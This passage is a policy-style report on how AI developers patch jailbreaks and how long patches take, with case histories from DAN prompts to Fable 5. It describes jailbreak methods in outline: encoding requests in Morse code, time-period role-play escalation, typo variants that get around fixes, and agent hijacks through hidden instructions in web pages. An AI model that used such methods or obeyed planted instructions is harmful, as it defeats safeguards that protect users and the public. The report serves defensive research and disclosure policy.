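How well one company's safeguards protect the public also depends on its competitors. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards can try another model. Making Fable 5 hard to jailbreak protects the public from misuse of abilities that only Fable 5 has, but an attacker has little reason to use Fable 5 for anything Grok 4.5 can do equally well, because Grok is far easier to jailbreak.

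## What counts as patching a jailbreak

Safeguards that fail on launch day may still prevent a lot of misuse if the developer patches the jailbreak quickly. But companies call very different results a fix, from blocking a single message to taking the whole model offline. The time to patch means little unless readers know which result the developer achieved.

### Four kinds of fix

Suppose a user gets a model to write malware by putting the request into Morse code. The developer could block that exact message, but the user could get around that by changing a few words. The developer could block the technique, so that no harmful request in Morse code works. It could block a whole class of techniques, in this case harmful requests in any code or cipher. Or it could leave the safeguards unchanged and remove access, by banning the user's account or withdrawing the model.

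| Outcome | What stops | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt blocked | That exact message | Send the same message again many times |
| Technique blocked | Harmful requests in Morse code | Put harmful requests that were not in the training data into Morse code |
| Class blocked | Harmful requests in any code | Try codes that the developer left out of the training data |
| Access removed: account banned | One user's access | Check that the user is locked out, then try the jailbreak from another account |
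| Access removed: model withdrawn | Everyone's access | Try every route to the model |

A jailbreak is a way of prompting rather than a single prompt, so a developer has patched it only when the technique stops working. Banning a user is not a patch, because the jailbreak still works for everyone else. Withdrawing the model is not a patch either, because it protects the public without fixing the model.

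A single failed retry is weak evidence that a jailbreak has been patched, because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a tester needs to see about 29 failures in a row, since an unpatched jailbreak would fail that many times in a row less than 5% of the time. Anthropic's claimed figure of over 99% for the new Fable 5 classifier covers one technique.

Claims to have patched a whole class of jailbreaks are the hardest to test because nobody can list every technique in the class. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes working around this by sorting known jailbreaks into types, training a classifier on all but one type, and testing it on the type left out.

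Classifiers can do badly on types of jailbreak that weren't in their training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used open classifier, on 100 unsafe requests. It caught 72% of them when they were plainly worded, and 50%, 20% and 12% when they were reworded using each of three disguises not in its training data.

A developer that withdraws a model has to close every route to it. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Banning one person can be hard, because a business customer may run an app for thousands of people through a single account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each person's messages, so that OpenAI can block one person without shutting down the app.

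### Updating a classifier

Most quick patches are classifier updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually precise timings for one such update. It describes the system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells to businesses that run chatbots.

After receiving a report, the developer reproduces the jailbreak, which rules out edited screenshots and can reveal which safeguard failed. Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it, which takes about two hours. They could automate this step but do it manually, partly to make it harder for attackers to feed the system bad examples.

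Software then generates variants. For a new jailbreak technique, a language model works out the rules of the disguise and applies them to harmful requests on ten subjects, so that the classifier learns the disguise rather than one request. It also disguises harmless requests in the same way, because a classifier trained only on harmful requests in Morse code might learn to block all Morse code, including messages from radio amateurs. Sangfor's system writes about 4,000 examples in five hours, half of them harmless, then spends another three hours removing faulty examples and concentrating the rest on cases that the current classifier gets wrong.

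Retraining takes about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Sangfor starts from the same base model each time and trains it on the examples kept from every earlier round, so that the classifier still detects old jailbreaks.

The system then tests the new classifier on new and old threats. It uses the F1 score, which is close to 100 only if a classifier catches nearly all the harmful messages and raises few false alarms. The new classifier is ready to deploy if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system goes back to generating examples. If the result is in between, the classifier gets about eight more hours of corrective training.

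One of Sangfor's updates shows why false alarms need separate attention. The original classifier already caught 97% of harmful messages that used a new role-play technique, so a test that counted only blocked jailbreaks would have found almost nothing to fix. But the classifier also flagged 67% of the harmless role-play messages. The update reduced that to 2% and raised the share of harmful messages caught to 98%.

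The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand. The 16 hours don't appear to include the review each version must pass before release, and they don't include the time before anyone noticed the jailbreak.

In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a less widely used language, because the models that write its training examples are weak in such languages. Most of the test messages came from Sangfor's own customers, but the classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on three published academic attacks, so the results don't rest on Sangfor's data alone. The system handles only single requests and replies, so it doesn't cover the jailbreaks that worked on GPT-5 and Grok 4 by escalating over several messages.

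Retraining the main model is much slower, as the eight-week wait for Astra's stronger refusals suggests. Sangfor's classifier performs only one task and has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), almost certainly a small fraction of a frontier model's. A developer that trains a frontier model to refuse more also has to check everything else the model does, because the training can make it less useful or undo older fixes. The advantage of retraining is that an attacker who gets past the classifier faces a model that is more likely to refuse.

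### One example and a thousand variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this way of patching after people publicly broke several promising defences within hours of their release. It suggested watching for new jailbreaks and quickly learning to block similar ones, instead of trying to build a defence that resists every attack.

They tested the idea on six known techniques, including ciphers, requests hidden inside coding tasks and conversations that escalate gradually. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that checked incoming messages. They gave each defence as little as one successful jailbreak per technique. A language model then tried 1,000 times per technique to write variants that copied the example's style but asked for something else harmful.

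The best of five defences retrained the classifier on these variants along with harmless messages. Given one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it hadn't been trained on by 93.6%. The altered cipher attacks, for example, used Morse code, while the classifier had been trained on other codes. This is some evidence that a few examples can block a class of attacks, though the altered attacks closely resembled the originals.

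Another defence, which needed less computation, searched messages for telltale text patterns. It also worked well against the original techniques after one example, but its effectiveness fell much more against the altered ones.

When the best defence learned only from the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over original and altered techniques. With the full set of variants, the figure fell to about 1.3%. At that rate, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 53 independent attempts.

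Real attackers would probably succeed more often than the attacks in this test, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, while a person can see which messages fail and adjust. False alarms were rare in the test but may be more common in real use, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection.

The team warned against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could cause great harm. An attacker may have that answer before the developer learns of the jailbreak.

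Anthropic included rapid response in its plan for the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this method as the one from the 2024 paper. It also reports that an attacker who gets tampered jailbreaks into the training process can make the updated classifier block harmless messages or miss harmful ones.

Other researchers have tried to shorten the wait for a report. Yang and colleagues built a classifier that flags messages unlike its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two training steps, though the slowest case took 38. Ming and colleagues later tested it on Sangfor's threats. Trained on Sangfor's examples, it scored above 92 on all three jailbreak techniques. But it never flagged two kinds of harmful misinformation, because the messages looked ordinary.

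*DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a classifier against an automated attacker that develops new jailbreaks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, but that figure doesn't measure how much harmless content it blocked.

The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, for example every week or month. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, so this search could easily miss a jailbreak that few people know about.

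### From 10% to zero on GPT-5.6

OpenAI added protections to GPT-5.6 that cut the success rate of its own best automated jailbreak from 10.0% of the test's cybersecurity tasks to zero. Each success required getting past all the safeguards in a session that could involve hundreds of steps, so the original rate was a serious weakness and the reduction was a real improvement.

However, OpenAI says only that the rate fell to 0% "for this attack". It used what it learned from the jailbreak to strengthen the safeguards, then tested them against the same jailbreak. The result covers more than one prompt, because the jailbreak had to work across different tasks, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a different jailbreak or an altered version of this one. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the search against the improved system and report how well the best new jailbreak worked.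 It would also have to report false alarms, since a system that blocked every cybersecurity request would also score 0%.

UK AISI's work on the same model came closer to a repeated search, because its testers attacked again after each round of fixes. They kept finding universal jailbreaks, which supports their expectation that similar ones would surface after launch.

Fixing individual jailbreaks may barely slow the testers down. Suppose the safeguards have 20 separate weaknesses, all equally easy to find. If OpenAI fixes five of them, the testers will need a third longer on average to find the next one, compared with four times as long if it fixes 15. OpenAI could fix 15 much faster by blocking classes of techniques than by handling one report at a time.

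More generally, similar jailbreaks are to be expected because, as CNAS (2026) points out, a safeguard learns only an approximate boundary between what to allow and what to block. Better data makes the boundary more accurate, but some errors remain for attackers to find.

### Google and the case for slow fixes

Google doubts that jailbreaks suit the usual process of reporting and repairing software flaws. In October 2025 it launched a programme that pays up to $20,000 for security flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content. Google asks people to report those through its products' feedback buttons instead.

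*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams use the details to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google has said elsewhere that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools. They could label an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down, but they received no acknowledgement. A form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them describe how a jailbreak worked.

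Google and its critics are partly talking about different kinds of fix. Training the main model to resist a jailbreak takes a long time, and nobody has found a way to remove the underlying weakness completely. But Peng and colleagues blocked techniques and their close variants using one example of each, and Sangfor does something similar in a commercial product in about a day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore have the stronger case on whether a quick patch is possible, although "a whole class" slightly overstates the evidence. LlamaGuard's poor results on unfamiliar disguises suggest that a patch may not block techniques very different from those it was trained on.

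Users could still give Google enough for a quick patch through its feedback buttons, since one recorded conversation may be enough to start generating variants. But Google would have to notice that conversation among all the other complaints, which would be much easier with a report that explains the method. Google also had a lot to gain from quick patches, because Gemini did far worse against known techniques in FAR.AI's tests than the Claude and GPT models, whose developers both use rapid response. Those developers may have spent more on safeguards overall, so we can't attribute all of the difference to faster patching.

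### Copies that nobody can update

None of these methods works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute explains that the developer no longer hosts the model, so it can't patch the weaknesses that people find.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but copies already downloaded will keep working. People install security updates for ordinary software to protect themselves from attackers, whereas someone who wants harmful answers from a downloaded model is the attacker and has good reason to keep the old copy. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can add a classifier, but that protects only its own service.

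Developers may be able to do more before release. UK AISI cites early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, though it's unclear how well this works in practice. Filtering the data would come too late for models that are already public, such as gpt-oss.

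## How long known jailbreaks stayed open

Developers can patch jailbreaks in the models they host, but they rarely publish the date of the patch. Only three of the nine cases compared here allow a rough estimate of how long the patch took. OpenAI took between four and nine months to weaken some role-play prompts from early 2023, three companies blocked a set of published attack strings within nine days that summer, and Anthropic took about three weeks to patch Fable 5 in 2026. In the other six cases, outsiders don't know whether or when the jailbreak stopped working.

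### What lasted 240 days

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, which they call "communities".

Shen and colleagues reported that five jailbreak prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That figure doesn't show when OpenAI fixed anything, because a prompt can stay on a website long after it stops working. Some writers nonetheless cite the paper for how long early jailbreaks took to patch. Failure-First, a research programme on AI safety, says in its history of jailbreaking that the earliest effective ones lasted over 240 days "before being patched".

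How long a jailbreak prompt stayed online mostly reflects how popular it was. Families of nine or more prompts circulated for an average of 208 days, and smaller families for 42. Users kept rewriting the popular prompts, so although the basic DAN family lasted 276 days, no single prompt in it necessarily worked for that long.

The paper has much better evidence on patching. OpenAI sold developers access to versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates, so the team could run the same jailbreaks on three of them. The table shows how often each version answered forbidden questions.

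| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | With an average prompt from the 11 main families | With the best of those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the forbidden questions included some about legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning, which GPT-3.5 often answered without a jailbreak. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when they were asked plainly, and 52% when they came with an average jailbreak prompt.

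The June update barely affected the jailbreaks, but the November one stopped most of them. People first posted prompts from one of the main families, "Developer Mode", on 8 February 2023. If those early prompts were typical, they kept working for between 125 and 271 days. The range is wide because the team had no version to test between June and November. The last new prompt in the basic DAN family appeared on 11 October, which might mean users had noticed these prompts no longer worked.

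The November fix was crude. It made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt attached than the same question on its own. The model even refused to add one and one when some of the prompts were attached. It had apparently learned to recognise the wording of well-known jailbreaks, whatever the user asked.

OpenAI had blocked many individual prompts but hadn't fully blocked the techniques behind them, so an attacker could get round the fix by changing the wording. Putting random typos into 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Attackers usually needed fewer than ten rewrites to do better than the original prompt.

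The fix also didn't reach everyone. Developers could apparently still use the March version nine months after its release, since Shen and colleagues tested it with some prompts from December 2023. An app built on that version would have remained vulnerable to the old jailbreaks.

OpenAI may have blocked some individual prompts much sooner. Failure-First dates a crackdown on DAN to around 9 January 2023, weeks after the first DAN prompts appeared, but gives little support for that date. It says Reddit users responded with new versions. If the date is right, it fits the pattern of quick fixes for particular wordings and slow ones for techniques.

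A jailbreak that one company has patched can still work on another company's model. Failure-First made five attempts with DAN-era prompts on each of two newer small models. None worked on Llama 3.2, and three worked on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Five attempts per model are far too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that the old prompts still worked on at least one newer model.

### Attack strings in July 2023

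People wrote the DAN prompts by hand, but in July 2023 *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) showed that software could produce jailbreaks automatically. Their program used the weights of open-weight models to find strings of characters that made those models more likely to comply when added to a forbidden request. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, although the program had no access to those models' weights.

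The team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attacks earlier in the week of publication, according to Metz (2023) in The New York Times. The paper came out on Thursday 27 July, so the companies had at most a few days' notice. By 2 August, all three had blocked the published attacks. However, Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent WIRED new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands.

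The companies therefore patched the published strings within about nine days of hearing about them, but not the technique. Zou and colleagues had written that some of the strings would probably stop working, but that it was unclear whether anyone could ever fully fix the underlying weakness. Researchers had spent about a decade trying to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems without success.

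Blocking the strings stopped people who could only copy them from the paper, but anyone able to run the program could make more. Recording this case as "patched in nine days" would be accurate only for the people who relied on the published strings.

### Time Bandit

In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar found a GPT-4o jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit. It worked by setting a conversation in a past century and gradually steering it towards a forbidden subject. According to SC Media, Kuszmar tried to reach OpenAI directly and then turned to CERT/CC. The German news site heise online reported that OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws.

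The CERT Coordination Center notified OpenAI of a security bypass vulnerability in ChatGPT-4o on 16 December 2024 and published its notice 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. The notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), states that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, but not when or how. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust, but didn't mention a specific fix.

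CERT/CC also tested the jailbreak and reproduced the result, making this one of the few cases where someone other than the finder did so. Several times in a row, ChatGPT deleted the testers' prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway.

The notice doesn't say whether CERT/CC tried the jailbreak again after OpenAI's changes. According to heise online, it still worked after OpenAI responded. OpenAI may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, which would justify the word "mitigated" but wouldn't count as a patch.

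The 45 days run from CERT/CC's notification to its publication, so they don't measure how long OpenAI took to patch the jailbreak. OpenAI could have finished before or after publication. The starting date of 16 December is also doubtful, because Kuszmar first contacted OpenAI shortly after finding the jailbreak, so the company arguably had its first report weeks earlier.

CERT/CC handled a second case in spring 2025, the two jailbreaks that worked on products from several companies. It notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. Most companies therefore had 50 days' notice, but X had 17. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) says that various companies had provided statements and altered their services.

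The company-by-company entries don't support that very well. Six of the seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have no statement on record. DeepSeek, the seventh, described the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw in its system, and said only that it would keep improving its protections. None of the entries has a date for a fix. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, which may partly explain the lack of replies.

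### No retest of GPT-5

OpenAI promised fixes in response to the GPT-5 jailbreak claims of August 2025. Tenable wrote in its post about jailbreaking the model that OpenAI was implementing them, and IT Brief Australia reported on 15 August, eight days after the launch, that the fixes were still in development. Searches found no announcement that OpenAI had finished, and no later test by NeuralTrust, SPLX or Tenable of whether their original jailbreaks still worked.

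Retesting would have taken these companies very little work, because each already had the prompts. But "GPT-5 jailbroken" makes a much better headline for a security firm than "GPT-5 jailbreak no longer works". The lack of follow-up may reflect the companies' incentives more than how quickly OpenAI acted.

In an earlier case, a researcher named Figueroa got GPT-4o to write attack code by encoding requests, in one case with emojis. SecurityWeek couldn't reproduce the jailbreaks when it wrote about them and concluded that OpenAI had patched them. That is plausible, but the article doesn't say how many times anyone tried, and a few failures would prove little. If OpenAI did patch the jailbreaks, the article shows only that it did so before publication.

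### One business day for ChatGPT Agent

The fastest fix that OpenAI has publicised was for security flaws rather than a jailbreak. In July 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for a user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI's team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then it combined the flaws with an agent hijack, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

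In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas a hijack turns the model against the user. CAISI's hijack depended on two ordinary software flaws as well as on fooling the model, so OpenAI could stop it by correcting the software, even if hidden instructions could still mislead the model. A jailbreak usually has no such flaw to correct. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the attack it fixed, or whether CAISI tried again afterwards. One business day is a plausible time for a software repair, but it is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak takes to patch.

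In a similar later case, the security company Zenity found a way to plant a hidden agent that took orders from an attacker by email and could use services the victim had already connected. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, according to SecurityWeek. But OpenAI doesn't fix every software flaw that quickly. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes a way around ChatGPT's check for malicious links. Its timeline starts on 10 December 2024, and the problem was still unresolved when Tenable published.

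The post about CAISI also covers a large set of real jailbreaks, which OpenAI treats differently. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, to others by changing its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining classifiers. Some of the attacks got harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

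OpenAI gives no report or fix dates for any of these. VentureBeat reports that testers found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes before the July launch. If so, OpenAI fixed those seven within about two and a half months, possibly much faster.

The evidence that these fixes worked is better than usual because UK AISI kept attacking the improved system. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while developing one. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account first. The safeguards could still fail, but UK AISI considered them substantially stronger than before, according to OpenAI, which chose what to quote.

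The same post gives a precise time for the fix that took a day but no fix times for more than a dozen jailbreak reports. Companies have much more reason to publicise quick fixes than slow ones, so an average of published fix times would probably be too short.

### Ten months after a report to xAI

xAI responded much worse to the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported in October 2025. He had still received only an automated reply when he and Gleave described the report on 3 August 2026. The jailbreak may not have stayed open for those ten months, because xAI could have fixed it without replying, or accidentally stopped it from working when it released a new model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether they tried it again. But a thorough fix seems unlikely, because FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found that Grok's defences were weak in every field except biology. Without a proper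 reply from xAI, Barton-Cooper also couldn't know whether publishing the method would put people at risk.

### The dated record

The table lists the cases but excludes the agent flaws, because they aren't jailbreaks. "Missing" means no public date was found.

| Jailbreak | Private report | Publication | Fix | Evidence that the fix worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts, GPT-3.5 | None known | From January 2023 | Between 13 June and 6 November 2023 | Shen and colleagues' average success rate fell from 67% to 10%, but typos restored part of it |
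| Automatically generated strings, three companies | Week of 24 July 2023 | 27 July 2023 | By 2 August 2023, published attacks only | New strings still worked |
| Encoded requests, GPT-4o | Missing | 2024 | Missing | SecurityWeek couldn't reproduce them |
| Time Bandit, GPT-4o | 16 December 2024, after earlier attempts | 30 January 2025 | Missing | OpenAI reportedly mitigated it, but it reportedly still worked |
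| Two jailbreaks of several companies' products | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Missing | No test found |
| UK AISI's biology jailbreaks, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | May to August 2025 | 12 September 2025, outline only | Missing | New jailbreaks became harder to find |
| Petrol-bomb and similar claims, GPT-5 | None known | From 8 August 2025 | Missing | No test found |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | October 2025 | 3 August 2026, outline only | Missing | No test found |
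| Amazon's finding, Fable 5 | 9 to 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic says over 99% blocked; CAISI tested the new safeguards |

The three cases with usable dates can't show a trend. The first fix came with a new version of the model, the second blocked particular strings, and the third was a classifier update during an 18-day government ban.

OpenAI took seven days to fix weak refusals that SecureBio had reported in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the clearest dated fix with an outside retest, but it isn't in the table because weak refusals aren't a jailbreak. The fix came before launch, and SecureBio already had a working relationship with OpenAI, which outsiders who find a jailbreak after launch rarely have.

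### Why so few dates are public

Some of the best evidence is confidential. Participants in OpenAI's bounty programme for biological and similar jailbreaks sign a confidentiality agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so they can't reveal when the company received a report or fixed the problem.

These agreements could stop people from learning about a weapons jailbreak and using it before it is patched, but that reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the patch works. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and could then publish. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

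The agreements may also leave other companies' models vulnerable for longer. Many jailbreaks work on several models, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second developer. Anthropic could therefore patch a jailbreak submitted to its biology programme while the same technique kept working on Gemini or Grok, whose developers might not learn of it until someone else found it.

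Many people who find jailbreaks have no suitable programme for reporting them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI instead directs people to a safety email address, the same one that sent Barton-Cooper the automated reply. Without a case number or an acknowledgement, it is hard to establish even the date from which to count how long a jailbreak stayed open.

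Established organisations do a little better. Gleave says that even with FAR.AI, developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI and several other organisations. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, which developed the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

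Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also keep companies quiet. A written record that a company knew about a dangerous jailbreak could help a victim prove negligence. The incentive is real, but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. An overworked safety team or a badly monitored inbox would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, since the sender keeps a copy.

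Developers also change their safeguards without announcing it. They have a decent reason, since a detailed account of a patch would help attackers get around it. A company could avoid that problem by publishing only the dates and severity of each jailbreak, but none of the major developers appears to do this regularly.

### New reporting channels in 2026

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets finders report the same jailbreak to other companies. This fixes two of the main problems with the older programmes. But the new programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where Anthropic still uses the restrictive terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in terms better than the size of the risk does, and the timing supports their view.

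The lack of payment could matter, since finding a serious jailbreak may take days of skilled work. Someone who wants money for one could apply to a bounty programme with strict terms or sell it to criminals. Anthropic has warned that researchers may turn to the black market if developers don't offer legitimate, well-paid channels.

Besides monitoring reports around the clock, Anthropic says it will deploy preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". An example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The commitment sets no deadline for finishing the work or for confirming the severity, which could be the slowest step if the company and the finder disagree.

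OpenAI gives no target response time or record of past responses for its own round-the-clock team. It also retests old jailbreaks on new models, which would be more useful for judging whether patches last if it published how many had started working again.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no count of the reports either team had received, no typical time to fix and no list of resolved cases. Anthropic later said that it knew of no critical cyber jailbreak, but it didn't say how quickly it had dealt with lesser ones. A few months is a short time to produce useful statistics, so their absence doesn't show that the programmes are failing.

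In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws without relying on each company's own programme. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, which would give each one a dated, independent record, something Barton-Cooper lacked when he wrote to xAI. But CERT/CC can't make companies answer, so its two jailbreak notices record when it told the companies but not when they fixed anything.

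Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by a common standard and warn every affected company at once. The companies would have a limited time to fix the jailbreak before the finder could discuss it publicly, and they would pay for the finder's reward. The clearinghouse would then publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take.

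The hardest part would be deciding what happens when the period ends without a fix. In ordinary software, the threat of publication pushes companies to hurry, but publishing a working biological weapons jailbreak would be reckless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to describe such jailbreaks only at a high level and keep the full prompts secret, which is much safer but puts less pressure on the company.

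The published times would also need careful definitions. Suppose a company fixes six of ten reported jailbreaks in two days each and never fixes the other four. If the clearinghouse counted only the fixed ones, the company's average time to fix would be two days. The company could get an equally low average by blocking the exact prompts, as in July 2023, and counting each block as a fix. A useful record would include the open cases, and someone outside the company would test every patch with altered versions of the jailbreak.

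The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that lets member companies share information about jailbreaks. This could shorten how long a technique keeps working across the industry, but the members don't publish how much they use the agreement. FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse would both depend on voluntary cooperation. The most reluctant company may well be the one whose models most need fixing, and so far SpaceXAI looks like the most likely candidate.
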